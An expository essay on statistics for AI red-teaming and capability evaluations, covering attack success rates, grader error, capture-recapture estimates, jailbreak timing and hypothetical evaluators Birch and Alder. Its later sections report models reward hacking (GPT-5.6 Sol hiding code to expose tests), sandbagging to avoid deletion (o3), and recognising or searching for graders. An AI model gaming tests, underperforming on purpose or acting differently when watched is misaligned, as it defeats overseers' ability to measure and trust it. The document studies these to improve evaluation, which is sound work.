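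However, distance tends to reflect the subject of a prompt more than the trick in it. Suppose one of Birch's testers finds that the model complies when the user claims to be a police officer, and uses this to ask about fraud in Spanish and about pathogens in English. The two prompts will look far apart, though a single fix might stop both. An attacking model rewarded for distance could learn to pad one successful trick with unrelated text. Style can also distort the measure, as Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge about their own maps of conversations.

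Counting distinct types of failure comes closest to what Alder needs to know, but someone has to decide what counts as one type. Birch could report dozens of types by counting each claimed profession separately, or just one by grouping all false claims together. A practical rule is to put two failures in the same type if the same fix would stop both. Birch won't know that for certain until Alder has tried the fix, so the count may change after the retest.

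### Comparing tests with real use

These measures describe only the tests. To find out whether the tests resemble what goes wrong in practice, an evaluator has to compare them with real conversations. *STAR* makes this comparison, and the results reflect poorly on red-teaming. Weidinger and colleagues grouped almost 15,000 conversations from four sources into 20 clusters by meaning. Three sources were red-teaming exercises: *STAR* itself, Anthropic's 2022 exercise with crowdworkers and the DEF CON event. The fourth was a set of real conversations with a commercial model, flagged because the model had behaved in an undesired way.

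The exercises concentrated on different topics. Anthropic's crowdworkers often asked for help with malicious acts, and many DEF CON participants tried to obtain passwords and private data. The *STAR* testers mostly stayed with race, gender and medicine, as instructed. Two clusters, one on advice and recommendations and one on software and image analysis, contained 44% of the flagged real conversations but fewer than 1% of the red-team conversations.

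Some of that gap is harmless. People may flag a conversation because the answer was useless, and *STAR* was never meant to cover software, nor could its testers upload documents as real users might. But three exercises with very different designs all covered almost nothing in the same area, which would be hard to notice without the real conversations for comparison.

Developers can keep making this comparison after release. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude write a short safety assessment after each response. With Claude Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June, they have also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Outside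 evaluators rarely see such data, so Birch would have to ask Alder for at least a summary by topic.

Real use also misses some failures. OpenAI notes that it shows only those that users happen to run into and monitors can detect, and that rare ones may take a long time to appear. The 78% in Anthropic's test is a share of what another classifier flagged, so it leaves out harmful conversations that both systems missed.

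### Estimating what the testers missed

Evaluators can sometimes estimate how many weaknesses a red team failed to find. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If 40% of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about 40% of all the fish. This is called the Lincoln–Petersen method.

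Suppose Birch has two teams search the same checkpoint without talking to each other. One finds 40 weaknesses and the other 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first team had therefore already found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the weaknesses there are, the total is 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. Written as a formula, this is

total ≈ (first team's finds × second team's finds) ÷ finds in common = (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100.

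Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different weaknesses, so about 42 of the estimated 100 remain. This estimate is rough because the teams found only 12 weaknesses in common. Even if chance were the only source of error, the total could be between about 65 and 130.

The calculation assumes that the model and its safeguards don't change between the two searches, and that neither team's findings affect the other's. Birch also has to recognise when two reports describe the same weakness. If it counts them as separate weaknesses, the overlap shrinks and the estimate grows. The most important assumption is that the weaknesses are about equally easy to find.

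That last assumption is almost certainly false for language models. Suppose a model has 200 weaknesses, of which 50 are easy to find and 150 are hard, and each team finds 60% of the easy ones and 4% of the hard ones. Each team finds 30 + 6 = 36, and the two lists share about 18, nearly all easy. The formula gives (36 × 36) ÷ 18 = 72, but the true number is 200. Since the teams found about 54 between them, Birch would tell Alder that about 18 weaknesses remained, when the actual number was about 146.

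Teams with similar habits cause this error even if they never communicate. Two groups of penetration testers who learned from the same published jailbreaks will find the same failures easy to spot, so their lists will overlap a lot and the estimate will be too low. Birch would do better to compare its penetration testers with linguists or an automated attacker, though differences between teams can also distort the result. If one team works only in English and the other only in Indonesian, their lists may hardly overlap, and the estimate will be much too high. Anthropic has argued in discussing a joint exercise with OpenAI that no single research team can explore every productive idea for an evaluation. The formula can estimate how much the teams missed only if both were free to look for the same failures.

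Another method, the Good–Turing estimate, needs only one team. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it from their codebreaking work in the Second World War. Suppose Birch has 200 successful attacks, sorted into types, and 18 of them are the only example of their type. The estimated chance that the next success will be of a new type is 18 ÷ 200, or 9%. To see why, imagine removing one of the 200 at random. The chance that its type doesn't appear among the other 199 is 18 in 200.

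The 9% applies to the next success, not to the next attempt. If Birch succeeds once in 30 attempts, it should expect a new type about once in 330 attempts, which can help it decide whether to pay for another week of testing. The 9% doesn't show how many types remain, since it could come from one fairly common type or a thousand rare ones. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a minimum. If nine types appeared exactly twice, at least about 18² ÷ (2 × 9) = 18 types are still unseen.

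Good–Turing assumes that the successes are independent draws from the same source, but red-teamers reuse what works. If one of Birch's testers runs a favourite jailbreak another 800 times and it works each time, the estimate falls from 9% to 18 ÷ 1,000 = 1.8%, although nobody has learned anything about the rest of the model. Birch can reduce the problem by counting each tester's repeated use of a trick once. Even then, the estimate only covers what this team would find next by the same methods, and a new tester with different habits might find something new on the first day.

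Software engineers have used Lincoln–Petersen to estimate how many faults code reviewers miss and Good–Turing to decide how long to keep testing a program automatically. No published red-team report on a language model seems to use either, though the data for a trial probably exists. The organisers of the Gray Swan competition could split their 2,000 participants at random into two groups and compare what each found. Anthropic has two lists of jailbreaks for its biological weapons classifiers, one from people and one from its automated system. The number of jailbreaks on both lists would allow a rough estimate of how many are on neither, if Anthropic also said which weaknesses it had fixed between April and October.

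## Measuring how often attacks succeed

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every answer that isn't a refusal counts as a successful attack, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 8.5%. This may well be a large improvement, but how closely 8.5% matches a real attacker's success rate depends on which requests OpenAI used, how many times it tried each, the model's settings, and how the grader told a success from a failure.

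### What the rate counts

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published attack success rates usually measure the share of requests that succeeded, not the share of attempts, and that studies differ in when they count a request as successful. Suppose Birch tries each of 40 harmful requests 25 times and gets two successes, both on the same request. Its success rate is 2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2% per attempt but 1 ÷ 40 = 2.5% per request. Both figures are correct, but a report that gives only one of them is close to useless unless it says which one it is.

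Chouldechova and colleagues treat a published attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. To define that probability, an evaluator has to specify the population of requests, the criterion for success, the conditions of the attack (including the model's settings) and the rule for combining several attempts at one request. Two rates are comparable only if both accurately estimate the same probability.

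Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older attack. The researchers took one response per request for the older attack. For the new one they took 392, eight at each of 49 settings, and had a scoring model pick the most promising response for the grader. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request 1% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. So two studies of the same model could report 1% and 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival.

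They then repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models, varying settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. The chance that a single response was harmful stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response in 49 tries rose with temperature.

This can happen because different spreads of risk can have the same average. For example, each of 100 requests might work 1% of the time, while in another set of 100, one always works and the rest never do. The average success rate is 1% in both sets. After 300 tries at each request, about 95 requests in the first set will have worked at least once, but only one in the second. Raising the temperature moved the Llama models towards the first pattern.

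Repeated sampling can also make a jailbreak look more effective than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests from another study to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study scored 88%, though with a different grader, and most of the others scored below 60%. An evaluator who reports a jailbreak's best-of-50 rate should therefore also report the best-of-50 rate for the unmodified requests.

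Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at the ten requests in the political activities category and judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly wouldn't in two, and was borderline in the other seven. A model that answers such requests sensibly scores worse than one that refuses them, which is also a flaw of refusal rates.

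### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Even if two evaluators agree on all of this, their graders will make mistakes. Suppose Birch's automated grader catches 90% of true successes and correctly rejects 95% of failures, and that it counts 8% of attempts as successful. The observed rate mixes true successes with failures that the grader wrongly flagged:

observed rate = catch rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

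Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-positive rate) = (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 3.5%.

In 1,000 attempts, about 35 would succeed and 965 would fail. The grader would catch 32 of the successes and wrongly count 48 of the failures as successes. So more than half of the 80 reported successes would be false, although the grader is right about 95% of the time.

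This problem gets worse as successes become rarer. If no attack had worked, Birch's grader would still have marked 5% of attempts as successes. If the observed rate is below 5%, the formula gives a negative number, which means that either the grader happened to produce fewer false positives than expected or Birch has the false-positive rate wrong.

The correction is only as accurate as the figures that go into it. If Birch's 5% came from people finding 20 mistakes among 400 failures, the real false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.1% to 7.6%. The true success rate could then range from about 5.6% down to 0.5%, a tenfold difference, before allowing for any other uncertainty.

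When successes are rare, it is often better to check each one. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack, and a panel of three models voted again on every apparent success. Birch checked each apparent success by hand in its first job for Alder, with two testers running the code. Rechecking removes false positives to the extent that the second check is reliable, but it can't recover successes that the first grader missed. To estimate how many were missed, somebody has to read a random sample of the supposed failures.

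A comparison of two models can be unfair even when the same grader scores both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on each of two systems succeed half the time, and the grader judges 80% of each system's answers correctly. Yet the measured success rates are 46% for one system and 60% for the other. It follows that the grader correctly identifies 76% of successes on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, while on the second those rates are 90% and 30%.

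Two graders often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely as compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a request may also cause a model to make up an answer, and some common graders count that answer as a successful attack. Evaluators therefore need separate grader error rates for each model and each kind of attack.

### How accurate graders are

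Graders do well when success is easy to define. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), the grader checked whether a reported software flaw matched a known one. Two security researchers independently marked 50 reports and agreed on all of them, and the grader's marks matched theirs on 48.

Harmful conversations are harder to grade. For *ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of long jailbreaking attempts, two doctoral students in cybersecurity marked conversations for policy violations. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, on a scale where 0 means two people agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree. That is good agreement, but it leaves a fair number of disputed cases. The researchers settled these by discussion and used the resulting labels to test three automated graders. The best grader had an F1 score of 86%, and the other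 two had 66% and 62%. F1 combines the share of violations a grader catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

*ATTCK-R* estimates that its grader has a false-positive rate of about 12% and a miss rate of about 15%, and that these cause an error of about 2.5 percentage points in the success rate. By the formula above, the error is that small only if the true rate is between roughly 35% and 54%, where false positives and misses nearly cancel out. If the true rate were 3%, the measured rate would be about 14%. The grader could therefore be adequate for comparing attacks on weak models but quite misleading on a well-defended one.

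Graders' errors often go mostly in one direction. The main grader in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers, and in all five of its mistakes it counted a safe answer as a successful attack. The strictest of the other graders made ten mistakes in the opposite direction. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared two automated graders with human raters across five target models. LlamaGuard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT-based grader made far fewer of those mistakes but agreed with the human raters less often overall, especially on answers from DeepSeek and Qwen3.

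Raw agreement can be high just because nearly every case has the same answer. The human raters in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* agreed 85.2% of the time on whether a response was coherent, but their kappa was only 0.24, because almost all the responses were coherent and the raters would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Red-teaming a strong model creates the same problem. If 2% of attacks succeed, a grader that marks every attack as failed is right 98% of the time. An evaluator should therefore report the grader's catch rate and false-positive rate separately.

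The grader's name is not enough to identify it either. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six published graders, five of which prompt a language model. Because results can vary with that model, the study uses the same one for all five where possible. It also counts partly successful jailbreaks as successes when it reduces human verdicts to yes or no. This is defensible, but a model that often gives vague, half-useful answers will look much worse than it would if only complete answers counted.

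### Repeated attempts and clean results

Now suppose the grader is perfect and an attack works 0.2% of the time. Alder could truthfully announce that 99.8% of attempts fail. An attacker who makes K independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

where p is the chance per attempt. For 1,000 attempts this is 1 − 0.998^1,000, or about 86%. Whether anybody can afford 1,000 attempts depends on the cost of each one and on how quickly Alder bans accounts, so the rate per attempt only becomes a risk once there is a threat model to go with it.

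Repetition also multiplies the grader's mistakes. A grader that wrongly flags 5% of failures will flag at least one of 20 failed attempts 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20). If Birch tries every request 20 times and counts a request as broken whenever the grader flags anything, it will report about 64% of requests as broken even if no attack worked. A best-of-20 rate needs either a nearly perfect grader or a person to confirm each flagged success.

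When no attack succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. With 300 attempts and a rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%. Evaluators therefore usually say that 300 attempts without a success rule out rates above 1% at 95% confidence, but don't rule out lower rates. For n attempts without a success, the highest rate not ruled out at that confidence level is approximately 3 ÷ n.

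This table shows how much clean testing it takes to say something useful about an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts.

| Attempts without a success | Highest rate still allowed | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 86% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

A few hundred attempts without a success can't support a claim that safeguards will hold against somebody who tries a thousand times. To support that claim by testing alone, Birch would need to make about sixty times as many attempts as the attacker.

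The limit also applies only to the average over the kind of attempts Birch made. If Birch tried 300 different requests once each, a particular request might still work every time, as long as requests like it are rare in the pool Birch drew from. If the grader misses 10% of successes, the limit rises only from 1% to about 1.1%, a negligible change here. False positives are a much bigger concern when rates are low.

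### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Brute-force testing becomes impractical well below the scale of a popular product, which may answer billions of queries a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at a larger scale from tests that produced none.

Two queries that a model refuses when each is tried once can still differ greatly in how likely they are to produce a harmful answer. One might have a chance of one in a billion and the other one in ten thousand. The evaluator can estimate this chance for each query, either from log-probabilities or by sampling many responses. Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest chances, so the task is to predict how high those get as the number of queries grows.

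Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as the worst flood in a century, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries exceeding a score should fall in a roughly straight line as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

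In practice, −ln p for the worst query should shrink by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer (−ln p ≈ 13.8) and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (−ln p ≈ 9.2), so the factor is two thirds. The worst of 10,000 should then have −ln p of about 6.1, or a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 a chance of about 1 in 60. An evaluator who saw 1,000 refusals could therefore warn that a much larger set of queries would probably include one with a realistic chance of working.

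To find the chance that anything goes wrong when the model answers n queries once each, Jones and colleagues multiply together the chances that each query fails to produce harm and subtract the result from 1:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This total can be high even when no single query is likely to work.

They tested the method on queries about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Over a wider range of sizes, that fell to 72%, and the typical error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by factors of thousands. Most of those probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute errors were under two percentage points. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries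 instead of the ten worst, underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence as a shortcut. A model can give the same information in many ways, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their predictions of whether the worst query would work more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

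The biggest limitation is that the test queries must come from the same population as those in real use. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their approach after each refusal, as a determined attacker does. They also never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require billions of queries. The forecast rests on ten queries, so another random sample could change it noticeably. I would trust the method to warn a developer that failures may soon appear after a clean beta test, but much less to certify that a model will resist skilled opponents.

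Without log-probabilities, estimating each query's probability of producing a harmful answer also takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed with importance sampling. The evaluator steers the model towards harmful answers so they turn up often, then corrects for how much more likely the steering made them. This requires more control over the model than most outside evaluators get.

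### A thousand attempts worth 93

The arithmetic for repeated attempts and clean results assumes that attempts are independent. Red-teamers reuse strategies, so their attempts rarely are. If a false pretext fails on one request, it will probably fail on the next too, so the second failure adds less information than the first.

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They measure the resemblance with a correlation, which is 0 if attempts that share a strategy are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always have the same result. When every strategy gets the same number of attempts,

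effective number of attempts = total attempts ÷ (1 + (attempts per strategy − 1) × correlation).

Suppose Birch makes 1,000 attempts, 50 with each of 20 strategies, and the correlation between attempts that share a strategy is 0.2. The effective number of attempts is 1,000 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.2) = 1,000 ÷ 10.8, or about 93. If all 1,000 fail, the highest success rate consistent with that result is about 3%, ten times the 0.3% Birch would get by treating the attempts as independent. If 8% succeed, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points instead of 1.7.

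More attempts with the same 20 strategies would add little. Ten thousand attempts would be worth about 99 independent ones, and no number would be worth more than 100 (20 ÷ 0.2). Spreading the original 1,000 attempts over 200 strategies would make them worth about 556. Birch should therefore spend its next week developing new strategies, and treat headlines about hundreds of thousands of automated attempts with some suspicion until it knows how many strategies they used.

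If enough attempts succeed, Birch can estimate the correlation from its own results by checking whether the successes cluster in a few strategies. If every attempt fails, Birch has to use a figure from an earlier test and say so. Attempts at the same request also resemble each other, so 93 may still be too high. AISI has released free tools for analysing grouped results, assessing automated graders and deciding when further testing is no longer worth the cost.

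Dependence also changes the attacker's odds. Suppose the 0.2% average comes from one strategy in 20 that works 4% of the time, while the other 19 never work. An attacker who picks one strategy at random and uses it for all 1,000 attempts has only a 5% chance of succeeding, while one who tries each strategy 50 times has an 87% chance. The average rate is the same in both cases, so a report should also give the rate for each strategy, or at least for the best one.

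### Hours until a universal jailbreak

A success rate measures attacks that somebody has already designed. For a skilled attacker, the harder part may be finding one that works, so UK AISI also reports how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, gave more of these times in a talk that month, and OpenAI published one for GPT-5.5 in 2026.

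| Test | Type of request | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| First of two systems released six months apart | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Second of those systems | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One system, two types of request | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| Recent systems from two developers | Biological misuse | About 30 minutes and about 5 hours |
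| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

The UK government described the change from 10 minutes to seven hours as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. There was probably real progress, since both attacks worked about equally well once found and the second system had withstood the attack methods AISI already knew. But Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, calls time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric". In this case, AISI's expert used an already public attack on the first system but had to invent one for the second, so the 10 minutes left out the time someone else had spent inventing the first attack. If the second attack were published, the seven hours might shrink to minutes as well.

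Few people do this work, so each figure may depend on one expert's luck. If each of the two times came from a single search, and search times followed an exponential distribution, like waits for a rare event, a 42-fold gap would be consistent with true averages that differ by as little as 8% or as much as a factor of 1,600. This range is too wide because experts don't search at random, but a single search per system is still weak evidence about the size of the improvement.

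The testers also improve. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time defenders make progress, so an hour of its work in 2026 may accomplish more than an hour in 2024. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team using an algorithm to send a model thousands of questions after it had refused. Expert hours don't include that computing, and a system that fell after six hours might have held out for weeks against a team without the algorithm.

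The hours AISI needs to find a successful attack differ from an ordinary attacker's because AISI has more access. For one round of tests on biological misuse, OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of its safety monitors, use helpful-only models and switch off some protections to test others separately. An outsider would presumably have needed longer. If a developer grants more access for its next model, AISI's time could fall even though the safeguards have improved.

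There is also no complete series of results across successive models. The biology figures come from unnamed systems, and the six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 concerns cyberattacks, which the developer may have defended against more or less heavily than biological misuse. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, AISI had no access to Anthropic's newest model before its release in September 2026, so a series based on AISI's tests would have a gap.

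In a better comparison, several experts who have not worked together would test both systems in the same week, in random order and with the same access. Repeating the test on an old system would show how much the testers had improved since they first tested it. The results should also include searches that found nothing. If an expert gives up after 40 hours, the entry should be "more than 40 hours", because leaving out that search would make the system look easier to break than it is.

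### Figures to report, and how to check them

A reader can check most of these calculations if the evaluator publishes about a dozen numbers. Here is what Birch might report after testing Alder's safeguards on 50 requests.

| Figure | Birch's entry |
|---|---|
| Requests | 50 on network break-ins, written by two penetration testers |
| Strategies and attempts | 20 strategies, each tried once on every request (1,000 attempts) |
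| Settings | Named checkpoint, all filters on, default temperature |
| Successes according to the grader | 80 |
| Grader check | Caught 180 of 200 known successes; wrongly flagged 20 of 400 known failures |
| Successes that people confirmed | 32, on 15 different requests |
| Best strategy | 11 confirmed successes in 50 attempts |
| Correlation within strategies | 0.2 |
| Expert time | 31 hours by two people, with access to the filters' scores |

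The grader's rate is 80 ÷ 1,000 = 8%, its catch rate is 180 ÷ 200 = 90%, and its false-positive rate is 20 ÷ 400 = 5%. The corrected rate is therefore (8% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 3.5%. The confirmed successes give almost the same answer, since finding 32 at a catch rate of 90% implies about 36 in all, or 3.6%. A large gap between the two answers would probably have meant that the grader made different mistakes on this test than on the material Birch used to check it.

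To calculate the margin of error, the reader divides 1,000 by 10.8 to get 93 effective attempts. The margin on the observed 8% is 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 93), or about 5.5 points. Dividing by 0.85 (the catch rate minus the false-positive rate) gives about 6.5 points on the corrected rate. The true rate for attacks of this kind could therefore be from almost zero to about 10%, even before counting the uncertainty in the grader check. If a competitor's model scored 6% on the same test, the two scores would not show which model was safer.

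The success rate per request is 15 ÷ 50 = 30%, which is comparable only with tests that also made 20 attempts at each request. The best strategy worked 22% of the time, and this figure matters most to an attacker who has heard about that strategy.

The correlation is the only entry that a reader can't recompute from the table. To make that possible, Birch would have to publish a spreadsheet with a row for each attempt, listing the settings, the grader's verdict, any human verdict, and code numbers for the request and the strategy. The rows wouldn't need to include the text of the attacks or the answers. Chouldechova and colleagues couldn't settle their own questions from other researchers' logs and had to run new experiments. A file of 1,000 short rows might have made those experiments unnecessary.

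## Checking that a result means what it seems to mean

Suppose Alder asks Birch how well Alder's new model, with its filters off, can attack networks. Birch sets 100 tasks, the model completes 60, and the grader makes no mistakes. The model's ability could still be well above or below 60%, so Birch reads the transcripts and sorts the runs by what happened in them.

| What the model did | Runs | Recorded as |
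|---|---|---|
| Solved the task as intended | 43 | Success |
| Got the answer by a shortcut | 12 | Success |
| Solved a task whose solution is published online | 5 | Success |
| Refused | 8 | Failure |
| Failed a task with a missing file | 4 | Failure |
| Failed a sound task | 28 | Failure |

OpenAI recommends that evaluators review samples for such problems in every assessment and report how any confirmed cases affected the score.

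### Shortcuts

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the task, the scorer or the harness instead of doing the work. It makes a model look more capable than it is. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours, but people then reviewed the successful runs, and excluding those that relied on reward hacking lowered the estimate to about 6. (Both figures are for tasks, measured in human working time, that the model should complete half the time.)

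The correction was much harder for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gave it more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

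| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If evaluators count runs in which the model cheated as failures, they assume that it would have failed without the shortcut, which may be too harsh. If they count those runs as successes, they assume that it would have succeeded. If they discard the runs, they assume that the model cheated on a typical mix of tasks, but discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

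METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research tasks. That conclusion is plausible, but it rests partly on OpenAI's own numbers, which an outside test is supposed to check.

A better correction is to close the loophole and run the affected tasks again. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so Birch could add an explicit rule against the shortcut. If the model breaks that rule too, Birch learns something about its propensities, regardless of the capability score.

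### Refusals, leaked answers and broken tasks

Refusals lower a capability score. For a test of practical laboratory knowledge, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) therefore reports both the original score and one that counts every refusal as a success. The second is an upper limit, because the model might have answered some of those questions wrongly. With refusals excluded, GPT-5.5 stayed below the experts' 80%, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. When a model scores this close to a threshold, how evaluators count a few refusals can determine whether it crosses.

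Upper limits can also mislead in comparisons. Suppose an old model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 5, and a new one answers 60 correctly and refuses 20. Their upper limits are 65% and 80%, although the new model has shown no extra knowledge. A better method is to repeat the refused questions on a version that refuses less. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation did something similar when its experts probed GPT-5.5's cyber skills, using a reduced-refusal version whenever the launch version refused.

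Contamination means the model has already seen the answers or can look them up during the test, which raises its score. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives results for MLE-bench, a set of past data science competitions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.7, compared with 15.8 for Meta's Muse Spark. Meta read the transcripts and found that both rivals seemed to recall winning solutions in some competitions. Meta has an obvious interest in this explanation, and Meta didn't estimate how much of the gap came from memory. An evaluator can check for contamination by asking the model for details of a task before showing it. The safest remedy is to write new tasks and keep them private.

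Broken tasks usually lower a score, because no model can find a missing file or match a wrong answer key. They can also raise it if somebody has left the solution in the environment. On OpenAI's test of whether models avoid hateful content, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. A developer has more reason to investigate a disappointing score than a pleasing one, so before seeing any results, Birch should have a person solve a sample of the tasks in the same environment.

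Birch can give a range for its 60% score. Dropping the four broken tasks leaves 96. If only the 43 intended solutions count, the score is 45%. If the shortcuts, the published solutions and the refusals also count as successes, it is 68 ÷ 96, or 71%. Birch could report that range next to the original score and narrow it by replacing or rerunning the 25 doubtful tasks. The 71% is an upper limit only if the model was really trying in the other 28.

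### Deliberate underperformance

A model that sandbags looks less capable than it is, and its failures can look like ordinary ones. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers, then submitted enough wrong ones to fail. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 also sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities.

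Evaluators can look for sandbagging by asking the same questions with and without a reason to fail, such as a penalty for success. If the model scores lower only when it has that reason, the higher score is the better estimate of its ability. However, this comparison can't detect a model that holds back both times, so evaluators also read the model's reasoning and, if they have access, fine-tune it to bring out hidden skills.

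Apollo ran such a comparison on GPT-5.5. In one condition, the model learned that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. It still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. But in 52% of the samples from this condition, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% when a high score carried no penalty. Sometimes it named the test as one for sandbagging.

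The penalty was therefore probably what made the test recognisable. GPT-5.5 may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have answered correctly because it didn't believe the threat. The other 48% of samples, in which it wrote little or nothing about a test, are somewhat reassuring. Even if all the wrong answers were in those samples, the model would have been wrong in only about 0.8% of them (0.4 ÷ 48). However, it may have recognised the test in those samples without writing that down.

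### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness most often makes a model look safer than it is, because the model avoids behaviour it expects testers to disapprove of. It can also lead the model to sandbag on tests of dangerous skills. Models sometimes misjudge what a test measures, so awareness can distort a result in a direction nobody predicted. Forkast, a news site, reports that in one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-6 Astra completely misjudged what Apollo was measuring in about 70% of the samples where it tried to game the test.

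Models have begun to mention tests much more often. Hobbhahn (2025) says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that Apollo, which he leads, first saw a model do this spontaneously with Claude Sonnet 3.7, in 1 or 2% of cases. In a later experimental OpenAI model, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late checkpoint of the same reinforcement learning run. The late checkpoint also regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it. In a separate experiment, Apollo and OpenAI removed training examples that mentioned evaluations, but awareness still increased during training.

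In Apollo's tests of OpenAI's 2026 models, the rate was 11.7% for GPT-5.3 Codex, 17.3% for GPT-5.4 and 22.1% for GPT-5.5. Forkast reports 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. That figure may not be comparable with the others, because a model that writes more reasoning has more opportunities to mention a test.

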